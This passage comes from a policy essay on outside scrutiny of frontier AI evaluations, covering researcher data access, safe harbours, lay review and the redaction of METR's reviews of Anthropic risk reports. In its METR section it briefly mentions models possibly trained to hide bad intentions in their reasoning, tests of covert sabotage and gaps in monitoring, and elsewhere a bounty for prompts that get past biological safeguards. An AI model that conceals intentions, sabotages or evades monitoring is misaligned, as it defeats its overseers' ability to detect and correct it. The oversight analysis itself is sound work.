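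Voluntary access can also end without warning. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed its widely used transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later.

### Access as a legal right

The European Union responded to this problem with Article 40 of its Digital Services Act. It lets vetted researchers demand internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, in order to study "systemic risks" such as harm to elections, public health or public security. A national regulator decides who qualifies, so a company can't refuse researchers just because they are critical of it.

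Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country or directly to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. That is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Applicants must show that they belong to a research organisation, are free of commercial interests, need the data and can keep it secure. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025).

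If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request". The company can ask for changes, for example because sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. According to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, the later steps are mediation, an access agreement and continuing checks, and researchers can lose access at any time.

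The scheme opened in late October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a set of notes on a conference talk, that they had still approved none by mid-September. Twelve days earlier, however, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using its access. They may have been thinking of the request about Google's AI summaries that AlgorithmWatch announced in the scheme's first week.

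One early application shows why approval is hard to get. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how a team from two Dutch universities asked for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, and the team applied on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application 80 working days later because it failed on five of seven points. One was proof that the applicants were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

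Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal procedure that a company could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security officers and data protection officers from the start. Few researchers have easy access to such people, so a strict scheme favours rich universities even if its rules treat everyone equally.

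Article 40 will soon apply to OpenAI, a frontier developer. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the new duties apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that researchers may be able to study more than ChatGPT's search function, because OpenAI must also assess risks from related systems. If they are right, a virologist could ask for data on how often ChatGPT's safeguards fail on dangerous biology questions.

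The article is less promising for checking evaluations before a release because it covers services that people already use. Vetting alone also takes about 80 working days, four times the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice gives external evaluators for most tests. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months, so an academic who applied when Mythos Preview appeared might still have been waiting for a decision when Mythos 5.1 came out.

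### Research without permission

Academics can also test a released model without joining any scheme, but they take a legal risk. Developers' terms usually forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and a researcher testing whether a model will help with pathogens looks much like an attacker. The developer can close the researcher's account or sue.

A safe harbour is a promise, made by a company or written into law, not to punish research that is done in good faith and follows agreed rules. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI. Developers would promise not to sue such researchers and not to suspend their accounts, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualified. The promise not to suspend accounts matters because lawsuits are rare, while a suspension can end a project in a day.

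Existing law protects researchers only in part. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether asking a model for dangerous advice counts as security research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change.

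Developers have offered some narrower forms of access. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get past ChatGPT's biological safeguards on ten questions. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their prompts and findings. The program protects people who find a flaw for OpenAI, but not those who want to publish a study of how often its safeguards fail.

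Companies can cut off or sue researchers who lack protection, as social media companies have done. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, which cut off their access to its data. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case the following year, but a junior academic might reasonably choose a safer subject rather than risk even a lawsuit they would win. In AI, researchers could end up testing only models with downloadable weights, whose developers can't cut off access, and leave the most widely used commercial models less examined.

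A safe harbour has to exclude people who merely call themselves researchers. Requiring researchers to register their plans beforehand and report dangerous findings privately would help. A safe harbour also doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models or evaluation records, so it complements structured access but cannot replace it.

### Selection, security and exclusion

Developers choose who joins their own programmes, and they can favour friendly researchers without openly rejecting critics. Among social media companies that handle applications themselves, Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters, while TikTok approves about three quarters. X may receive worse applications, but outsiders can't tell. It would be better for an outside panel to choose. If there are more qualified applicants than places, a lottery would be fairer than letting the developer pick.

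Universities' security varies widely, and students and visitors come and go. In the invented break-even example used earlier, a reviewer from another field brought a benefit of 0.4 units, and a leak of redacted material would do 20 units of harm. Admitting that reviewer makes sense only if the chance of a leak is below 0.4/20, or 2%. The same professor might meet that limit in a secure environment and exceed it on a laboratory laptop, so access should depend more on the security of the environment than on the prestige of the university.

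Nationality is a harder problem. Article 40 is open to researchers outside the EU, but American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. Many doctoral students in AI at American universities are foreign citizens. Similar rules helped to defeat the 2012 plan to give vetted scientists the details of the bird flu papers. Excluding people by nationality also removes many of those best placed to test a model in languages other than English. Some of them could still take part by submitting code that runs on data they never see, if the results they receive contain nothing the rules restrict.

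### Which materials suit this route

| Material | How academics could use it |
|---|---|
| Test designs, thresholds and their earlier versions | Developers can publish most of these with hazardous details removed |
| Scores for each participant and each gate | In a secure environment, with checks on results |
| Private question sets | Through approved code in an enclave, without reading the questions |
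| Transcripts and written protocols | Mainly through code, with redacted samples for reading |
| Helpful-only model | Rarely, for a few vetted people on the developer's servers, with full logging |
| Weights of a closed model | Not at all |

In the table, most decisions before a release go to reviewers who can start sooner than academics. Academics are better suited to questions that stay open for years, such as how well a written protocol predicts success in a laboratory. They could also compare results across companies if developers put the records of each trial in a shared environment when they release a model.

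Five trials with the size and design of Anthropic's virology trial would have 60 people with a model and 30 without. If the models had similar effects, researchers who combined the data could detect a difference of (1.96 + 1.64) × √(1/60 + 1/30) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for one trial. No developer could do that analysis with only its own records, and competitors might be more willing to share their data with a university than with each other.

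## What people without technical expertise or clearance can review

With enough data, a researcher could estimate how often a protocol with four mistakes would still work in a laboratory, but data cannot settle how much danger a society should accept so that vaccine researchers can have a better assistant. Extended peer review would give people without technical training a formal role in judging how much danger is acceptable. This is its most contested proposal, especially when the evidence is too dangerous for them to see.

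### Findings and value judgements

The conclusion of a dangerous capability evaluation mixes technical findings, such as how much a model helps an attacker, with value judgements about how much risk is tolerable, whose harm counts and which benefits justify a release. To take invented numbers, suppose evaluators conclude that releasing a model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people, an average of 100 deaths a year. The model would also speed up medical research enough to save 150 lives a year. Someone who only counts lives would release it, but someone else could accept both numbers and still refuse, because a million sudden deaths could break a society or because the people who would die never agreed to the gamble. They would not settle this disagreement by learning which virus was involved.

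Real estimates would be much vaguer. If evaluators could only say that the chance was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the average would be between 10 and 1,000 deaths a year. Deciding how cautious to be with a range that wide is also a value judgement.

The table applies this split to Anthropic's virology trial.

| Question | Kind of judgement | What someone needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
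| Did the graders count the critical failures correctly? | Technical | The written protocols, which are hazardous |
| Would a protocol with few failures work in a laboratory? | Technical | Laboratory results, which are hazardous |
| How large a chance of missing a real danger is acceptable? | Value | A plain explanation of false negatives |
| How few failures should trigger stronger safeguards? | Both | An estimate of how each possible threshold would affect the chance of an attack |
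| Do the benefits of release justify the remaining risk? | Value | Ranges for the risks and benefits, and who would bear or receive them |

People without clearance can answer the value questions if someone who has seen the hazardous material explains what it implies. Anthropic describes the remaining risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low but not negligible", which is too vague to help them much. A rough range or a comparison with a familiar risk would be much more useful to them and of little use to an attacker. A developer might reply that it has no reliable numbers, but then it also lacked them when it decided to accept the risk.

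### How AIDS activists changed clinical trials

Laypeople have sometimes improved the technical side of research too. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how American AIDS activists changed the way researchers tested drugs. Researchers wanted clean data, so they often excluded patients who were taking other medicines or had taken them before. One activist, Terry Sutton, could not join a trial of a drug he hoped would save his sight, because he had already tried another drug for the same condition.

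The activists argued that these rules made the data worse. Some patients lied to get into trials, and others secretly took forbidden medicines once they were in, so researchers did not know what they were measuring. Patients knew about this because they and their friends were doing it.

The activists also learned the science. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and his list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first talk, but said Harrington later became an important contributor. The activists also found allies among medical researchers who already thought trials should resemble ordinary treatment more closely.

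Researchers then admitted a wider range of patients to trials and let participants take other medicines. Activists won full voting seats on the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and their votes helped decide which studies received money. Epstein calls what they gained an "advisory jurisdiction", which is typically unstable, and it did not give them control of any scientific question. Researchers kept using controlled trials, and some leading activists came to prefer stricter trials as hopes of a quick cure faded.

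Their success also divided the movement into "lay expert" activists, who sat on committees, and "lay lay" activists, who did not. The lay experts were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. One activist later said she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists.

The AIDS activists had two advantages that the public lacks with AI. Researchers needed patients' cooperation to run their trials, whereas an AI developer can easily recruit other volunteers. The activists could also study whatever they liked, but someone who learned enough virology to assess Anthropic's protocols would still need vetting before reading them.

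An outside reviewer without technical expertise or clearance could help check whether participants in a trial cheated. If members of a control group secretly used another AI model, the difference between the groups would shrink and the trial could miss a real danger. Participants are more likely than statisticians to know whether this happened, and the reviewer could survey them anonymously.

### The commissions around French nuclear sites

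France has given laypeople a permanent role in monitoring a dangerous industry, nuclear power. In 1977, residents and local politicians who had failed to stop a plant at Fessenheim obtained a commission to monitor it, and other sites copied the idea. A 2006 law gave these local information commissions legal status. There are now 35, according to *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026), a joint statement by the nuclear regulator (ASNR), a national transparency committee (HCTISN) and the commissions' federation (ANCCLI). In 2017 they had nearly 3,000 unpaid members, about half of them elected officials, according to the regulator, then called ASN. The others include environmental groups, trade unions, businesses and people with useful expertise. The plant's operator and the regulator attend but cannot vote.

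*Local Liaison Committees and National Association of Local Liaison Committees* (Baudé, Gadbois and colleagues, 2009) describes several cases in which commissions made a difference. At the coastal Gravelines plant, the commission asked what an oil spill would do to the water supply, and in 2004 the operator installed floating barriers. Near the Valduc nuclear weapons site, a commission used lichens to reconstruct past releases of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The site's owner eventually disclosed the history of its releases.

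After transformers caught fire at the Blayais plant in 2005, the operator said there was no danger to the public. A commission member from the regional fire service confirmed that the burning fluid could have released dioxins, which are highly toxic. The commission also found that France had banned this type of transformer in 1987, although existing ones could stay in use until 2010. When the operator planned to bring in replacements of the same type from other plants, the regulator refused permission. Baudé and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell how much the commission's pressure contributed. The evidence may also be biased in the commissions' favour, because they wrote the original case studies.

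Commissions can order expert studies and measurements, and the government must consult them on projects that require a public inquiry. But they have no decision-making power, and Baudé and colleagues report that operators and regulators too often ignored their letters, even after the 2006 law. Their members can join an inspection only if the operator agrees. In 2020, ASN was giving the commissions and their federation about €1.25 million a year, which would be less than €36,000 per commission if split equally, although regional authorities also contributed.

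Much of this arrangement could be copied for AI, although a model has no neighbours. Outsiders can test a released model without the owner's help, much as the commission tested lichens. A similar body for AI could include hospital staff, network managers and employees of the developer, and have a budget for hiring its own experts. Most of the French commissions' useful questions came from knowledge of a place or a job, and their members didn't need to understand reactor physics to ask about an oil spill.

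### Citizens' panels on how much risk to accept

In a citizens' panel, randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that such panels are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept to pursue those values. This argument does not extend to diagnosing an urgent technical incident.

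In early 2024 the Belgian government brought together about 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI. Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) reports that the residents were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and recommended treating them as high risk. When the panel's report was launched, some people questioned whether this recommendation was fair, because the Act may already cover certain political uses of deepfakes adequately. The official risk category that the panel challenged is partly a value judgement, but the panel's view also depended on how well it understood the law.

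Other panels have used different designs. A Swiss assembly met for four full days in November 2025, after its organisers surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. For the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's consumer AI law in October 2025. The organisers compared the participants' views with those of control groups. None of these panels was mainly about catastrophic risk.

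A panel on dangerous capabilities could meet before developers run their tests and answer questions such as how much added risk of an epidemic it would accept in return for faster medical research. Specialists would then convert its answer into a test threshold. They would also have to explain publicly how they did so, since a developer could otherwise choose a threshold that suited it.

The panel's reasons would matter more than its vote count. If 60% of a random panel of 60 people favoured a limit, support in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%, because the margin of error is about 12 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/60)). Even this range assumes that people who accept the invitation think like those who decline.

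### Seats for civil society

Panels usually disband once they have reported, so someone else has to monitor what happens afterwards. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* calls for permanent public participation in AI governance and warns that governance without it will lack legitimacy. One way would be to give patient groups, health workers' unions and consumer organisations seats on a body that oversees a developer's evaluations.

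These members would read papers with the hazardous details removed. They should be able to demand written answers, as the Gravelines commission did when it sent 59 questions in response to plans for a new type of fuel. They should probably not sit on the company's own board, because directors' legal duties to the company could conflict with speaking for the public.

The organisations should choose their own representatives, since a developer would be tempted to pick agreeable ones. Fixed terms would help with a problem AIDS activists had, when committee members lost touch with the people they represented.

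### Legislators who can see the secrets

Nobody can tell whether a document needs to stay secret without reading it. France faced this problem during a public debate on a new reactor at Flamanville. An anti-nuclear network's written contribution cited a secret document about whether the reactor could survive an aircraft crash, and the organisers removed the passage. The *Rapport de restitution du groupe de travail dit « Accès à l'information »* (2006), published by the national commission for public debate (CNDP), describes a proposed compromise in which experts with different views on nuclear power would read the secret files and tell the public how good the assessments were, without revealing their contents. Talks with the government failed, and national environmental groups left the debate.

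Industrial secrets proved easier to handle. The operator signed confidentiality agreements that gave an independent scientists' group, and later the Flamanville commission and its advisers, access to safety files. AI developers could use similar agreements to share trade secrets, even if they let only vetted specialists see hazardous biological information.

Elected representatives have a stronger claim to see state secrets, but they do not always have the right. Defence secrecy prevented a French parliamentary inquiry into nuclear safety, which reported in 2018, from checking many of the assurances it received. *Proposition de loi tendant à la création d'une délégation parlementaire au nucléaire* (Pompili, Christophe and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed a group of five deputies and five senators who would have access to secrets by virtue of their office. The executive would not have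 vetted them, because that would have let the government decide who could scrutinise it. The group could have inspected sites and documents, with help from cleared staff, and would have published a yearly report without secrets. A senior manager at the plants' operator supported the idea of cleared legislators, saying that he could tell them much more than he could say in public.

Members of the US Congress can already read classified information without vetting, but they do not always do so. Before the 2002 vote on war with Iraq, reportedly no more than six senators read beyond the five-page summary of the main intelligence assessment. Those who do read secrets may be unable to act on them. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not explain why, and the public learned of the interpretation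 only through Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

For AI, a small committee from several parties, with its own technical staff, could check whether CAISI had found a danger that the government was keeping secret. It would rarely need to see a pathogen protocol. Its staff could confirm that the withheld material was hazardous, and its members could compare the official conclusion with the evaluators' own.

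### Objections to lay review

Lay review can easily become a token gesture. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 randomly chosen people in 2019 and 2020. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them, and members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account. Events can also be too short. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day meeting of 99 people in 2026 that covered skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, which cannot have left much time for any of them. A regulator could require developers either to adopt the limit a panel recommends or to publish their reasons for rejecting it.

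Whoever writes a panel's briefing can also influence its decision. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year sounds smaller than a 3% chance over 30 years, though the two are about the same (1 − 0.999^30). To limit this influence, opposing sides can write the briefing together, and the panel can call its own witnesses. Control groups like Stanford's show whether taking part changed people's minds, but not whether the information was fair. Running two panels with briefings by rival teams would be a better check. If both chose similar limits, the briefing probably had little effect.

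Panels are too slow to judge each new model, but they could set limits on acceptable harm in advance, since those limits go out of date more slowly than test scores. The panel would need to meet again if a developer wanted to change what a threshold meant, as Anthropic did with its CB-2 threshold.

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that badly designed outside scrutiny can create a false sense of security. A developer could advertise that citizens had reviewed its model when they had seen only a summary. Citizen panels should therefore set limits and let technical reviewers judge whether a model meets them. Panel reports should also list what the panels did not see. Lay oversight does not always make people complacent. France has had local nuclear commissions for decades, and 46% of French people were still worried about ageing plants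 in a 2026 survey cited by ASNR, HCTISN and ANCCLI.

Lay reviewers may also object to the choice of dangers to test for. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. Dangerous capability evaluations focus on rare catastrophes, while many people are more likely to suffer from fraud, deepfakes or an unfair automated decision. This is a reason to add other assessments rather than weaken the existing ones, since virologists can't test for all of these harms and an epidemic could kill far more people than fraud.

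The choice of whose risks to measure also matters within existing tests. A cyber evaluation built around large companies' networks may be a poor guide to the risks facing a small hospital with old computers and no security team. Organisers should ask a panel which harms it wants developers to test for, and to whom, before asking how much risk it would accept.

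## Who decides what reviewers may publish

Six METR employees may see Anthropic's internal evidence. Everyone else, including legislators, citizens' panels and statisticians at other universities, can check only what those six are allowed to publish. The publication rules therefore determine how much extended peer review can cover.

If an outside reviewer of the virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview could confirm only that a review took place, readers would learn nothing about the trial. If the reviewer could also say that the evidence did not support the company's claim, but not why, a regulator or board member could start asking questions. If the reviewer could add that the control group had six people, statisticians could judge the objection, and publishing the participants' scores as well would let them redo the analysis.

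### Veto, approval, delay and redaction

The strongest power a developer can have over a review is a veto, which drug companies have used. In 1987 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare the thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions. The manufacturer paid for the study under a contract that let it block publication. Dong found the drugs equivalent, and in 1995 the company stopped her paper shortly before a leading medical journal was due to print it. The paper came out two years later.

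A veto makes the published record look too good, as does a clause that lets a developer withdraw after bad findings. Suppose evaluators review 100 evaluations and criticise 20 of them, and developers veto half of the critical reviews. Readers would see 90 reviews, of which 10, or 11%, were critical. They could correct for this if they knew that ten reviews were missing, so evaluators should be free to announce a review when it begins. Anthropic allowed this even while it held a veto, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

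A developer's right to approve reports is close to a veto, since the developer can keep asking for changes until it likes the text. Delaying a report can be just as effective, because a review published after a model's release cannot influence the decision to release it. A developer that only has a right to redact can remove passages but must allow the rest to be published.

Under a weaker arrangement, the developer only gets notice. METR sent the four companies covered in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a draft a week before publication and made clear that it was not asking for approval. It made minor edits in response. But the companies could redact their own non-public information and withdraw partway through for any reason, so METR did not have full editorial control.

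An evaluator with full control over publication would alone decide what was too dangerous to print. That is reasonable for a criticism of sample size but risky for a passage about pathogens, because dangerous information can't be withdrawn once it is published. Someone with biosecurity expertise should check such passages, but that person need not work for the developer.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

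In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations.

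The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Such a ban would be a problem while there are so few evaluators. Another person told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

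According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, but it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts.

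Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent. If that description is right, the contract gives evaluators much more freedom to publish than the terms Anthropic and OpenAI described.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that METR had begun working inside the company and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but according to EconoTimes, the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

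METR can publish the conclusions from its work at Anthropic without permission, but a firm new to Anthropic needs the company's approval, which could take a long time unless the contract sets a deadline. A new firm may not know which details are sensitive, but giving Anthropic a right to redact them would solve this. Accenture has the largest commercial stake in Anthropic's success of any evaluator, and if it counts as new, it also has the least freedom to criticise the company.

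Anthropic's description of its established evaluators was also too generous for some work still under way. A week after the Reuters report, METR published a review that Anthropic had the right to veto under the older terms they had agreed to.

### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much the hidden evidence can matter. The reviews cover automated AI research and the danger of a model acting against its developer, not biological weapons.

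| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full report, an internal review of it, sample test data, written answers, and interviews | Review before publication, informally limited to protecting confidential information | Nothing |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The full report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point |
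| May 2026: automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | An internal review, some monitoring results, and details of a staff survey | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| October 2026: misaligned models | The internal version of the report only | Redaction and veto | No redactions; METR made minor edits after feedback |
| November 2026: automated research | The private version of the report and extensive other data | Redaction of any non-public information | It cut most of the evidence METR found most informative from an accompanying assessment |

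In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic removed technical details about its training methods, how its models differed and the state of its research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the cuts reasonable. The only cuts that mattered to METR's assessment were an estimate of how much Anthropic had scaled up the computing used to train Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. This information helped persuade METR that the conclusion about Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1, although METR could not verify the scaling estimates directly.

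METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not publish the answers, but it published the list of assumptions, so other experts could suggest what it had missed. METR also wanted to check the answers against what employees believed, but managed to interview only one.

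By March 2026, Anthropic was cutting very little from the public report. It made five redactions, four of them labelled as intellectual property. METR thought that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that part of one redacted passage could have been public. The cuts had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Private correspondence had more effect on METR's views of individual points. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own. After learning how the models' scale and training differed, METR thought the predecessor's behaviour offered little reassurance. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. That made METR slightly less worried about sabotage but slightly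 more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments.

METR published separate reviews of the original report, dated 11 February, and the revision Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones from the second review. Publishing both lets readers see what Anthropic fixed under pressure, which a single polished review would not show.

The May review shows how a small private detail can change the meaning of a public result. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five at first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so an accurate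 summary would have been that fifteen put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. The fifteen answers also gave little reassurance, because "below 50%" was the lowest option and could mean 1% or 49%.

In October, the withheld evidence made the company look worse. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of monitoring gaps could help someone exploit them. Withholding them still made the public report more reassuring than the private one, but Jurkovic and colleagues could correct that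 impression without publishing any of the examples.

The November reviews concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called that figure more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording matched its best guess but left out its uncertainty.

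METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low and found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted the accompanying assessment of how fast research was going by October, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they hid.

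Anthropic did not suppress METR's main conclusions in any of these reviews, even when it had a veto. But the hidden evidence was much more important in autumn 2026 than in March. Anthropic had also shown METR far more by then, and evidence about how a company speeds up its research is very close to a trade secret, so the change does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. A virology trial should need fewer such cuts, since a rival would learn little from the size of its control group.

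### Limiting what a developer can cut

In November, Anthropic's right to redact covered any non-public information, which includes almost everything an evaluator working inside a company sees. A contract could instead allow redaction only of details that would help an attacker, unfixed security weaknesses, and specific trade secrets. It could also forbid redacting the evaluator's conclusion, the limits on its access, and disagreements among staff. If the developer objects to an exact figure for computing power, the evaluator could publish a range.

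Narrow grounds would not settle every case. Anthropic's stated reason in November could be self-interested, public-spirited or both, because revealing its training secrets could also help a careless competitor.

Readers also need to know whether a redaction affects the conclusion. In 2025 and March 2026, METR judged redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affected its disagreements with the report. The last matters most to readers, and an evaluator should also say whether the hidden evidence makes the risk look higher or lower. The evaluator could also publish two estimates, one from the public evidence and one from everything it saw. The May review came close to this, since METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the original report alone.

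In its four-company report, METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was subjective. The report omits, without a note, some interesting details that supported its main claims. It would be better to mark every cut where it occurs, as Anthropic did in its 2025 report, and explain the important ones.

When an evaluator and a developer disagree about whether to cut a passage before publication, an outside arbiter could decide. One model is the US government's Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which hears appeals from people whose requests to declassify documents have failed. It has released at least some text in most of the cases it has decided, which suggests that agencies often withhold too much. An arbiter for AI would need a biosecurity adviser and a deadline of perhaps ten working days.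 If it missed the deadline, commercial information could become public automatically, while hazardous information stayed secret until it ruled. Adding an arbiter would increase the risk of a leak, but the arbiter would need to read only the disputed passages.

Developers can publish some evidence later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A developer could similarly set expiry dates for redactions. A security weakness might stay secret until the developer has fixed it, and training details until they are a generation or two out of date. Instructions for making a virus would stay secret indefinitely. Delayed evidence comes too late for the people deciding whether to release a model, but it would help researchers check whether the evaluators had interpreted it correctly. Cotra's worry about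 building safety standards on private judgement is a good reason to publish it eventually.

Governments could receive the missing material in a confidential annex. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each model it covers, while the public may get only a summary. But that report comes from the developer, so it is not the same as an evaluator's uncut review. The evaluator should send the annex directly to the government so that the developer cannot edit it. A legislator with security clearance could also use the annex to check whether officials had ignored a warning. However, the annex would be another copy that someone could steal, and a developer might use it as an excuse to shorten the public version.

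### What a public report should contain

Redaction rules limit what a developer can remove from a review, but they don't require the original evaluation report to contain useful information. McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard sets out what a developer should disclose about tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and supply a three-page template. The first version covers question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test and gives preliminary guidance for trials with human participants.

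The middle column of the table summarises the standard. The last column is a rough judgement of where publication could be dangerous.

| Part of the report | What the developer should disclose | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The ability and threat model concerned, which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and a sample question with a response | The sample question, if it is realistic |
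| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, how the test's makers wrote and checked the grading criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | Detailed grading criteria |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how testers drew out its abilities | Techniques for getting past refusals |
| Model's results | Average or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | Little for total scores, more for individual laboratory steps |
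| Human comparison | Who took part, how they performed and how their test differed from the model's, or why no comparison was suitable | Little |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and what would disprove it, whether the developer fixed this beforehand, predictions for the near future, time to interpret the results before deployment, and notable disagreements | Little |

The last row contains some of the most useful information for a reviewer and almost nothing that would help an attacker. A developer can hardly claim that biosecurity prevents it from disclosing that its specialists had two days to interpret a test, or that one of them objected to the conclusion. Such disclosures would be embarrassing, which may be why a standard has to call for them.

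When a detail is hazardous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave it out of the report, show it to an independent third party such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party instead. For example, the developer might withhold a real question from the Virology Capabilities Test, and the institute might confirm that the question was relevant and that the graders had marked the answer correctly. Readers would have to trust the institute about that question but could check the rest of the report themselves.

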